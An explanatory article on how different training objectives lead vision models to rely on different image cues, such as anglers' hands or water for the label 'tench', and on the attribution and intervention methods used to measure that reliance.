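# How training objectives change which evidence a vision model uses for the same label

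## Labels, training objectives and evidence

A vision model is a program that takes an image as input and returns information about it, often a label such as "fish". Almost all current vision models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are set by training on a large collection of images. Two networks can give the same photograph the same label while responding to different parts of it. Part of the reason is the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, which differs a great deal between current models.

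A cue is a property of an image that can support a label. In a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, the cues include scales, the outline of a fish, hands, a face, water and possibly a picture agency's watermark. Only the scales and outline belong to the fish. But in a collection where most photographs of fish come from anglers, hands and water also predict the label "fish", and a watermark does too if one agency supplied many of those photographs.

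Tench, a type of fish, is one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the standard training set for image classifiers through the 2010s. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that scores small patches of an image separately, then found the highest-scoring patches for each category. For tench, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up like a trophy. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, also found human features tied to the tench category. They found a similar problem with watermarks in the Granny Smith category, where 90 of the 1,300 training photographs carried a watermark, 53 of them from a single agency. When Boreiko and colleagues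 added that agency's watermark to the test images, the precision of a standard network's "granny smith" label (the share of those answers that were correct) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%.

A cue such as the fingers holding a tench can raise a model's score for the label without being necessary for the answer. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested an ImageNet model on 40 web photographs of tench in each of three situations. The model recognised all 40 fish in people's hands, 39 of the 40 in nets and 35 of the 40 underwater. Five misses underwater against none in hands is thin evidence of a weakness underwater, but the net photographs show that this model doesn't need a person holding the fish.

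### What a representation contains and what a decision uses

In each training step, the model processes a batch of images, a formula turns its outputs into a single number called the loss, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the formula uses only the predicted and correct labels, a given prediction has the same loss whether the model based it on a fish's scales or on the fingers holding the fish.

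Most vision models have two parts, an encoder and a readout. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation, commonly several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The readout turns the representation into a label. The representation can contain information that the readout doesn't use.

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on artificial images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained each network to name one property, then froze its weights and fitted a linear decoder to its internal activity to recover the other properties. The decoders identified these properties at rates above chance, although less accurately than before training. A network trained to name shapes therefore still contained information about colour, even though colour carried no information about the correct answer.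 This result shows that colour was available to the network, but not that the network used it to name shapes.

In a second experiment, either of two properties was enough to predict the label perfectly, but the networks did not represent them equally. When the properties were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable, while shape was harder to decode in some layers than it had been before training. So when fish and anglers appear together, there is no reason to expect a model to rely on both equally.

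Reliance is a separate quantity that describes what a decision uses. It is how much a model's output changes when someone removes or alters a cue. If painting riverbank over the angler's hands lowers the score for "fish" from 0.9 to 0.4, the model relies heavily on the hands, whatever else its representation contains. If the score stays at 0.9, the model does not rely on the hands for that image, at least while the other cues remain. A model that can use either the hands or the fish may show little change when only one of them is removed.

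### Four kinds of model and four ways to a label

A classifier learns from images that each have one label. For each category, its readout computes a class score, which is a weighted sum of the values in the representation. A further step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct category. With natural logarithms, the loss for an image labelled "tench" is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "tench" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. The predicted label is the category with the highest score. In Brendel and Bethge's model, the image's score for a category is the average of its patch scores, so a patch of fingers adds to the "tench" total in the same way as a patch of scales.

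An object detector learns from images in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and named it. Its loss penalises both wrong names and badly placed boxes. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for a category, and a fish counts as detected if any box scores above a chosen threshold for "fish". This ties the label to a place in the image, but the surroundings can still affect the score, because many detectors score a box using features that earlier layers have mixed with the surroundings. Cropping the image before classification prevents this. In the classification experiments of *The Fishnet Open Images Database* (2021), a dataset for monitoring fisheries, the classifier received only the rectangle cut out around each fish, so nothing outside it could affect the species label.

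Self-supervised learning uses images without labels. One common form takes two random crops of the same photograph, alters their colours, and trains the encoder to give both crops similar representations. Contrastive versions also push the representations of different photographs apart. These models have no output called "fish". To get one, a researcher freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its representations of labelled images. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) fitted such probes for 16 ImageNet categories of fish, using encoders that turned out to respond to the people in the pictures. Because the probe has its own training images, it can learn to associate anglers with fish even if the encoder's training never involved the word "fish".

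The last kind learns from images paired with captions. CLIP, the best-known family, has one encoder for images and another for text, and its contrastive objective pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the captions of other images. To label an image by zero-shot classification, a user writes a sentence for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a tench", and picks the label whose sentence has the representation closest to the image's.

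The wording of those sentences is part of the readout. *What does a platypus look like?* (2022) uses a language model to write the descriptions and lists fifty of them for tench. Most describe it as a freshwater fish of the carp family. Some mention a pond or "swimming in water", another mentions a white background, and one names the wrong family. A prompt that mentions a pond can make water part of the label's meaning after training, without changing either encoder.

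The same label therefore comes from four different computations. For the classifier, "fish" means that its score was the highest on a fixed list. For the detector, it means that at least one box passed a threshold. The probe's output is a weighted sum fitted to a particular set of labelled images. CLIP picks whichever of the user's sentences is nearest to the image, so its answer depends on the alternatives as well as the image. The angler is evidence against "a fish" if the other option is "a person", but may count in its favour if the other option is "a truck".

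Models that answer in the same way do not necessarily use the same cue. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, to find which surrounding object made the biggest difference to how accurately each recognised a tench. The object was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the other two, and accuracy differed by between 5.3 and 22 percentage points. Photographs with and without these objects can differ in other ways, so the results suggest candidate cues but do not prove that the models rely on them.

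### Why test accuracy cannot identify the cue

Developers normally hold back a random part of their images and measure accuracy on it. Because the split is random, features that appear together in the training images also appear together in the test images. If nearly every fish in the collection is photographed with an angler, nearly every fish in the test set will be too.

If two models disagree on a fraction *d* of the test images, their accuracies can differ by at most *d*. Suppose 98 of every 100 test photographs of fish include an angler, and no other photograph does. A model that responds only to anglers will miss two of every 100 fish photographs, and a model that responds to fish can easily miss as many for ordinary reasons such as blur. The two models would be easier to tell apart with a narrower label such as "tench". If anglers also hold up salmon and sturgeon, an angler is good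 evidence for "fish" but much poorer evidence for "tench", and the first model's mistakes between species would show that it relies on anglers.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on test images made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to new positions, because it had learned to classify them by position.

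A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. Relying on one differs from overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones of the same kind. An ordinary test uses such new images, so it reveals overfitting, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes it, often with a high score.

Models that share an objective and a dataset can also use different evidence for the same label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a training procedure as underspecified when many different settings of the weights reach the same accuracy on held-out data. If accuracy is the only criterion, the choice among these models is arbitrary, and they can behave quite differently in use. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), researchers deliberately produced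 such a set by training three models under a constraint that pushed them towards different features. The models gave identical answers to most questions about images but relied on different visual clues.

Psychologists met the same difficulty a century earlier with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst reports that Hans gave 90 to 100% correct answers when the questioner knew the solution and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Counting correct answers in ordinary performances would not have revealed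 this, because knowing the answer and moving the head always occurred together.

The Clever Hans effect is a correct output that rests on an irrelevant cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to image classifiers. It compared two models with high test accuracy on a public photograph collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a printed source tag. Attribution maps, which assign each image region a share of the output, highlighted the horse and rider for one model and the tag for the other. Cutting out the tag lowered the second model's "horse" score but barely changed the first model's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the second model's answer from "car" to "horse". A January 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, still uses the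 term for reliance on backgrounds, textures, watermarks and many other cues.

### What counts as a right reason

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on how one views the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", even in the example of stars and moons. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. This definition does little to settle which cues are irrelevant, because a cue such as water may reliably indicate a tench without being what makes the fish a tench.

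Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers use the word "spurious", starting from 65 papers, and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, whether they held up on new data, whether a human would use them, or whether using them did harm. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to respond to a metal token that radiology technicians place on patients. The token is a spurious cue by all four criteria, so the choice of criterion doesn't matter in this case.

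Whether a model should use water as evidence depends on what the model is for. If an angling club wants to separate its members' snapshots of fishing trips from everything else, water, rods and hands are fair evidence, because the label describes an occasion. For market inspectors who photograph tench on crushed ice, water is a shortcut, because it predicted the label in the training photographs but is missing from theirs. For a biologist surveying lakes, habitat is real evidence about species, and naturalists use it too. But if the survey is meant to discover whether tench have spread into new waters, using the type of water as evidence partly assumes the answer.

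A model is right for the right reason when its output is correct and relies on cues that count as evidence for the task and still predict the label where the model will be used. To check these two conditions on the cues, someone must state what the model will be used for and, for the first condition, also decide what the label is supposed to mean.

In some cases, it is fairly clear that a model is using the wrong evidence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature harmful when it is enough to trigger the label without the object present. For example, a classifier labels photographs of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". The equivalent for the tench would be labeling a photograph of an empty-handed angler "fish", which is wrong for any user who wants the label to mean that the picture contains a fish.

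## How to measure which cues a model uses

Researchers have two main ways to find out which cues a vision model relies on. Attribution divides the model's output among the regions of an unaltered image. Intervention changes one cue and records how the output changes. This measures reliance directly, because a model relies on a cue to the extent that changing the cue changes its output. But researchers must first choose which cue to change, whereas an attribution map covers the whole image and can reveal a cue they hadn't considered.

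### Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

The simplest attribution maps show the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A gradient map therefore shows where a small edit would change the score most, but other pixels may have contributed more to the score itself.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) explain the difference between gradient maps and decompositions with a linear classifier, whose score is the sum over all pixels of the pixel's value *x* times a weight *w*. A gradient map assigns each pixel *w*² (or the absolute value of *w*), whatever the pixel contains. A decomposition assigns it *x* × *w*, which is nonzero only if a feature is present there and the classifier responds to it. Suppose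 a "fish" classifier has a weight of 3 for a hand in the lower left corner, and the photograph has no hand there, so *x* is 0. The gradient map still highlights the corner, but the decomposition assigns it 0. Samek and colleagues show the same effect in a deep network's response to a photograph of a scooter. The gradients were large over the empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would have raised the "scooter" score.

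Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) extends decomposition to deep networks. It starts from the class score and works backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit holds a share of the score, its relevance, and passes this on to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. One version of the rule is:

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w⁺_ij / Σ_k x_k w⁺_kj ] R_j

Here x_i is the activity of unit *i*, w⁺_ij is its weight to unit *j* in the next layer (or zero if that weight is negative), and R_j is the relevance of unit *j*. If unit *j* has a relevance of 0.9 and receives inputs of 2 and 1 from two units, the first gets 0.6 and the second 0.3. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score. Other versions also assign negative relevance, which marks evidence against the label. Samek and colleagues note that no single rule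 suits every model and dataset, so the map depends partly on the researcher's choice of rule.

Because the shares add up, a researcher can compare the total inside an object's box with the total outside it. Samek and colleagues report this comparison for 20 categories in a public photo collection. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings had a much larger share for chairs and sofas. They also report a test of the maps in which researchers disturbed the highest-ranked regions first and tracked the class score. The score fell faster when they followed LRP's ranking than when they followed the gradient map's, so LRP was better at finding the regions the score depended on.

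### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a cheaper method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score at every position in each of them. It averages these gradients over all positions, which gives a single weight α_k for feature map A_k. The heat map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

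heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose one filter responds to scales and another to hands, and their weights for "tench" are 0.5 and 0.2. Where the scale filter has a value of 2 and the hand filter 0, the heat is 1.0. Where the hand filter has a value of 3 and the scale filter 0, the heat is 0.6. Both regions light up, but the fish is brighter. (Real filters seldom correspond so neatly to one thing.)

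The Grad-CAM map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. They point out that it can locate a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat, because the stripes and the rest of the animal fall in the same few cells. For the tench, the map can separate the fish from the angler but not the fish's outline from its scales. Setting negative values to zero also hides any region that counted against the label.

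### One box, two images, or an image and a sentence

Grad-CAM and LRP both explain a number that the model produces, which for a classifier is usually a class score. Other kinds of model produce different numbers, so maps that look alike can explain different quantities.

An object detector scores each box separately. If an angler holds up two tench and the detector finds both, the explanation should cover the score of one particular box. Ordinary Grad-CAM tends to highlight every object of the same class, because it averages the gradients over all positions. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) instead keeps a separate, slightly smoothed weight for each position, which yields a map for one detection. It can also explain a box's coordinates instead of its class score, which is useful because a detector may use one region to classify the fish and another to find its left edge. An older method, D-RISE,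 repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the detection changes. It needs no access to the detector's internals, but Zhao and Chan report that it takes about three minutes per image with 5,000 masks, compared with about two milliseconds for one ODAM map.

Self-supervised encoders have no class score. One option is to map the encoder's activity without using labels, as Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024) do in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* by weighting the feature maps according to the direction in which they vary most. Such a map shows where the encoder responds strongly, but it isn't tied to any decision. Another option is to explain the training loss. Bouayed and colleagues object that a contrastive loss depends on the other images in the batch and on how the training procedure alters each image, so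 the map would change with both.

A third option is to explain why the encoder represents two images as similar. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) develops BiLRP for this purpose. The similarity is a dot product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two representations. If the encoder is linear, this sum splits exactly into terms that each involve one feature of the first image and one feature of the second. A pair of features gets credit if both are present and the encoder responds to them jointly. A single-image map can't show this, because a hand in one photograph adds to the similarity only through something in the other.

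For deep networks, BiLRP computes an LRP map for each number in each image's representation, multiplies the matching maps from the two images and adds up the products to give a score for every pair of regions. In networks built from simple rectifying units without constant offsets, these scores add up to the similarity. If two photographs of tench had a similarity of 0.8, BiLRP might assign 0.5 to the pair of hands, 0.2 to the pair of faces and 0.1 to the pair of fish. Because the right explanation for a neural network is rarely known, Eberle and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained to copy a hand-written similarity rule, for which they knew the right explanation.

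Hands can make the representations of two images similar without having much effect on the predicted label, because a linear probe trained later can give little weight to the part of the representation that encodes them. After using BiLRP to find that self-supervised encoders responded to people in photographs of fish, Kauffmann and colleagues therefore measured the probes' accuracy when the presence of people no longer helped to predict the species.

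For CLIP, the number is the similarity between an image and a sentence. A heat map over the image alone shows which regions raised the similarity to the sentence as a whole. It doesn't show which region matched which word. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, solve this by crediting pairs of words and image patches. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of image *a* and caption *b*, they start from:

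f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

where r_a is a black image and r_b is an empty caption. This is the part of the similarity that depends on having both the image and the caption. They then divide it among pairs of patches and words, using gradients averaged along a straight path from the blank inputs to the real ones. With the caption "an angler holding a tench", a user could select the word "tench" and see whether it matched the fish or the hands. The scores add up to roughly the full similarity as long as the blank inputs have almost no similarity to anything. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models often matched words to the right objects, but how well they did so varied greatly between kinds of object, and the typical errors included contexts that usually accompany the object.

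The wording of the sentence can also change the map. In *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a gradient method for CLIP, naming a colour shifted the heat towards objects of that colour, while adding a location word such as "left" had no effect. A zero-shot label also depends on the competing sentences, so explaining the difference between two similarities is often more useful than explaining one alone. If a hand in the image raises the similarity to "a photo of a fish" and to "a photo of a person" by the same amount, it doesn't affect the choice between them, even though both maps highlight it.

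Attribution methods can give different results even for the same model, image and sentence. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) applied seven methods to CLIP and drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each map. Six of the methods used the same encoder. On a collection of artworks depicting saints and their attributes, the share of each method's boxes that matched the annotated object ranged from 24% to 52% among these six. (Two boxes match if they share at least 30% of the area they cover together.) The best of the six, CLIP Surgery, modifies the model's computation to make the map. Finding the object also does not prove that a map is correct, because if a model recognises fish by the angler, an accurate map should highlight the angler and not the fish.

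### Inverted patch maps

Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. A separate class token gathers information from the patches and normally supplies the representation for the readout. One way to make a map with little computation is to apply the readout to every patch token as if it were the class token. For CLIP, this means comparing each patch token with a sentence such as "a photo of a tench". One would expect the patches on the fish to score highest.

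In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this expectation on 25 transformers with classification readouts and 26 trained on images and captions. For each model, they computed the share of images in which patches on the object scored higher on average than patches on the background. They called a model aligned if the share was at least two thirds and inverted if it was below one third.

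Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, and most of those had shares above 90%. All 26 image-text models were inverted. The shares were between 2.0% and 4.3% for OpenAI's three CLIP models, and similarly low for MetaCLIP and most versions of OpenCLIP, which are CLIP models that other groups trained on other data. For these models, the background scored higher than the object for the object's name in nearly every photograph.

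Further experiments don't support the simple explanation that the contrastive loss causes this inversion. CLIP's loss compares each image with all the captions in the batch. Schaffer and colleagues suspected that this shared comparison was the cause, so they trained a SigLIP model, whose loss treats each image-caption pair separately. It was also inverted, with a share of 22.5%. Inversion also occurred without captions. Four of the classifiers were inverted, even though all the classifiers were accurate. Two of the four were small versions of a model called DeiT, and the other two were trained with a different optimisation method.

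Schaffer and colleagues then trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial images, some as classifiers and some with a contrastive loss. Both groups included aligned and inverted models. Which kind a model became depended heavily on how much the object varied compared with the background, and sometimes changed when only the random seed was different. For a very simple transformer, they also proved that different weights can produce identical class scores while the patch map is aligned, inverted or blank, so a loss computed from those scores is the same for all three. Real models trained on captions are consistently inverted, but the contrastive loss has not been shown to be the cause.

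The result undermines a common figure that places a classifier's map beside a CLIP model's map of the same photograph. If the fish is bright in the first and the water is bright in the second, that does not establish that CLIP relies on the water. CLIP models produce maps with bright backgrounds for nearly all photographs, and the theorem shows that two models with identical outputs can have opposite maps. Schaffer and colleagues studied only maps that apply the readout directly to patches, not gradient-based methods, so their finding may not apply to Grad-CAM or to the paired attributions of Moeller and colleagues.

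### Noise on the object and noise on the background

An intervention needs only the model's answers, so it avoids the problem of interpreting internal activity. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this purpose called RIVAL10, with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck, and a hand-drawn outline of the object in each photograph. To compare classifiers, self-supervised models and CLIP models fairly, they froze each encoder and trained a linear readout for the ten classes. Every model then reached more than 90% accuracy on clean images.

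They added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, with ten repetitions for each of roughly 5,000 test images. That makes about 350,000 trials per model. If noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background, the model is more sensitive to the object. The raw gap between the two accuracies is hard to compare across models, though, because some models withstand noise of any kind much better than others. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) corrects for this:

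RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(m, 1 − m))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and *m* is their mean. Suppose a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The mean is 70%, so the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m* is 0.3, and RFS is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with this mean could have. Here that is 60 points (100% and 40%), and the actual gap of 20 points is a third of it. A model with accuracies of 95% and 75% has the same 20-point gap but an RFS of 0.67, because a mean of 85% allows a gap of at most 30 points. An RFS of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the model's evidence comes from the object.

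The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of zero means that both kinds of noise reduce accuracy equally, whether by a lot or a little. Moayeri and colleagues also define a version for single images, which replaces the two accuracies with the model's probabilities for the correct class. Since a large background receives more total noise than a small object, they repeated the analysis with noise adjusted for this and got similar results.

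RFS differed considerably between training objectives and between architectures. Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for the models, kept the brighter part of each map, and measured its overlap with the outline of the object. Average overlap was similar across models whose RFS differed widely, so anyone who had only the maps would have concluded that the models depended on the object about equally.

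The overlap shows where the positive influence on a score lies but not how strong it is, because the map is cut off at a threshold. RFS measures how many answers go wrong when noise obscures a region. The noise test is therefore better evidence that one model relies on backgrounds more than another. The maps were still useful for finding candidate cues. Moayeri and colleagues sorted the photographs by how little the map favoured the object, and found ships for which the models responded to water and coastline, and birds for which they responded to twigs and branches.

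Noise tests can mislead too, because in many networks, features computed for one part of the image mix with those of its neighbours. Noise on the water can then disrupt how the network processes the fish, lowering accuracy even if the network never used water as evidence for "fish". RFS also treats the background as a single cue, so it can't distinguish reliance on the angler from reliance on the water.

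### Masking, conflicting cues and suppressed cues

Masking removes a region of the image instead of disturbing it. Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey and measured accuracy again. They then trained new linear readouts on the grey-background images, which helps explain any drop in accuracy. If a new readout restores the accuracy, the representation still contained enough information about the object, but the old readout did not use it. If not, the encoder lost that information when the background was removed. Only the transformers recovered high accuracy with new readouts.

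A grey rectangle is also unusual in a photograph, and a model may respond to that. Painting riverbank over the angler's hands looks more like a real photograph, but it adds one cue while removing another. It is therefore worth trying more than one replacement.

Masks and noise can't separate cues that occupy the same place, such as the outline of a fish and its scales. For those, researchers use cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a model answers "cat" for 40 of 100 such images, "elephant" for 20 and something else for 40, its shape bias is 40 / 60, or 67%. The calculation excludes the 40 other answers, so a model can have a high shape bias even if most of its answers match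 neither cue.

Suppression tests weaken one cue and leave the other in place. Cutting an image into tiles and shuffling them destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture, while smoothing removes much of the texture but mostly keeps the shape. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the weakened cue. Suppression and cue-conflict tests can give different results, because a model that follows texture when the cues conflict may still classify images well by shape when the texture is gone.

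### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the label

A researcher can also remove as much of the image as possible without changing the model's label, rather than choosing a cue to remove. The remaining pixels are called a minimal sufficient pixel set. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) computed such sets with a program called ReX. ReX divides the image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them and checks which combinations keep the original label. It then splits the useful parts further, and repeats the process from several random starting divisions. It uses the results to rank the pixels, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. The resulting set is an approximation, because finding the true minimum would take too much computation.

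Kelly and colleagues compared which pixels 15 ImageNet classifiers from five families needed to produce their original labels on 1,000 photographs. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion weights, needed less than 6% of the image on average, while the three Inception models, an older convolutional design, needed around 25%. The researchers measured the overlap between two models' sets of pixels with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared pixels. Among the best models of the five families, average overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The difference in set size explains part of this low overlap. But even if the Inception set contained every pixel in EVA Giant's set, the coefficient would be only about 0.38. The measured value for that pair was 0.14, so the sets also differed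 in location.

All the models had their final training on the same ImageNet categories and processed the same photographs, and ReX used the same settings and random seed throughout. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap on photographs that the five best models had all classified correctly. When they compared correct with incorrect answers, they used a statistical model to allow for differences in accuracy, and found that the sets for wrong answers were larger by 2.6% of the image. The results show that accurate classifiers can need very different pixels for the same label. But the models differed in architecture, size, input resolution and earlier training data, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training objective.

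A small set is also ambiguous. Nearly all the images that ReX creates are mostly blank, unlike ordinary photographs. A model with a small set may need little evidence, or it may just handle blank images well. A set can be sufficient without the model relying on it. Kelly and colleagues show a photograph of a peacock with several separate sets, each enough to produce the label alone. Removing one might change nothing, because the others remain.

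## Models trained on labels: classifiers and object detectors

Classifiers and object detectors both learn from labels people give to things in photographs, and detectors also learn from boxes around the objects. The boxes change which cues can lower the loss, but the objects' surroundings are still useful to the detector.

### How cross-entropy weighs two cues

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the categories, not only the correct one. For *K* categories with scores z_1 to z_K, of which *y* is correct, the full formula is:

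p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

L = −log p_y

A training step raises the correct category's weight on a number *h* in the representation in proportion to (1 − p_y) × *h*, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives that category. Suppose a classifier gives "tench" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a tench, and the representation has a 1 for scales and a 2 for hands. The weight on scales then rises by 0.4 times the step size, and the weight on hands by 0.8 times. Training on photographs of other categories that contain hands lowers the weight on hands. After many steps, a cue keeps a large weight if it occurs more often with tench than with the other categories, whether or not it is part of the fish.

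A small example shows what the best possible classifier does with two cues. Half the photographs in a collection have the label "fish" and half have the label "no fish". A fish-like outline agrees with the label 90% of the time, and water in the background agrees with it 95% of the time. Within each class, the errors of the two cues are independent. Let *a* be 1 if the outline is present and −1 if it is absent, and let *b* be the same for water. The classifier with the lowest average loss adds up the log-odds of the two cues:

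score for "fish" = ln(0.90 / 0.10) × a + ln(0.95 / 0.05) × b = 2.20a + 2.94b

The probability of "fish" is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), which gives four cases:

| Outline | Water | Share of fish photographs | Probability of "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 85.5% | 0.994 |
| present | absent | 4.5% | 0.32 |
| absent | present | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| absent | absent | 0.5% | 0.006 |

An image of a fish on a kitchen table belongs in the second row. Its score is 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, so the classifier labels it "no fish", while it labels an image of an empty lake "fish".

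A classifier that uses only the outline has an average loss of 0.33, one that uses only the water has 0.20, and one that uses both has 0.12, so training favours using both. The three classifiers' accuracies are 90%, 95% and 95%, respectively. The classifier that uses both follows the water whenever the two cues conflict, so adding the outline improves its probabilities without changing any predicted labels. Where water does not predict fish, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the outline-only classifier stays at 90%.

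If water had agreed with the label only 85% of the time, its weight would have been 1.73, and the classifier would have followed the outline whenever the two cues disagreed. An ideal classifier thus ranks cues by how well they predict the label, but trained networks often don't.

### Predictive cues and easily learned cues

In one experiment, Hermann and Lampinen set a reliable but difficult cue against an easier and less reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. A single weighted sum could extract the easy cue from the first half of the string. The difficult cue, in the second half, depended on an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. The researchers kept the difficult cue matching the label 90% of the time and varied the reliability of the easy one. To measure how much the network relied on each cue, they tested it on strings in which the other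 cue no longer predicted the label.

The network already preferred the easy cue when it was right only 80% of the time. In the terms of the example above, the ideal weights would have been 1.39 for the easy cue and 2.20 for the difficult one, so the network chose the wrong side in a conflict. In their image experiments with two perfectly predictive cues, shape won over texture, just as colour had won over shape. The same order held for how easily a linear decoder could recover these properties from a network before any training. (Ordinary photographs can give a different result for shape and texture.)

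*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that influence how much a model relies on a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The paper measures shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the more available cue minus a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on it, so using a cue as much as the data justify does not count as bias.

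In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave evidence about the label. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) relied more on the larger shape's colour. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle's colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than objects do, so size could explain part of the influence of backgrounds.

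Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in more realistic images, from a dataset that combines birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. If errors in the two cues are independent, an ideal classifier follows the bird in every conflict as long as the background is right less than 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the trained network's accuracy on conflicting images fell steeply, much more than the ideal classifier's. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those images, even though none of these changes made the bird a better predictor of the label.

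They also analyse very wide two-layer networks mathematically. A network with no nonlinear step has no availability bias. With the common rectifying step, which sets negative values to zero, it is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive cues. The proof relies on approximations, but experiments with small networks agreed with it and also showed that the bias grows with depth.

Models can learn a shortcut even when a perfect cue is available. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, each made up of 300 numbers. One number was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10 to make it easier for the model to use. The other 298 were random noise. The trained model classified all 1,000 examples correctly,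 but its accuracy was below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

Cross-entropy helps cause this, because it never reaches zero. After the model has classified every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by making the scores larger. Gradient descent then tends towards the solution that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. The shortcut is ten times as large as the true cue, so it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. The shortcut is wrong on about 100 training examples, and the model memorises these from the noise.

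This result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have no availability bias, because their inputs contained only the two cues, with no noise from which a model could memorise exceptions. Real photographs have plenty of incidental detail, so in this respect they are more like the inputs Puli and colleagues used.

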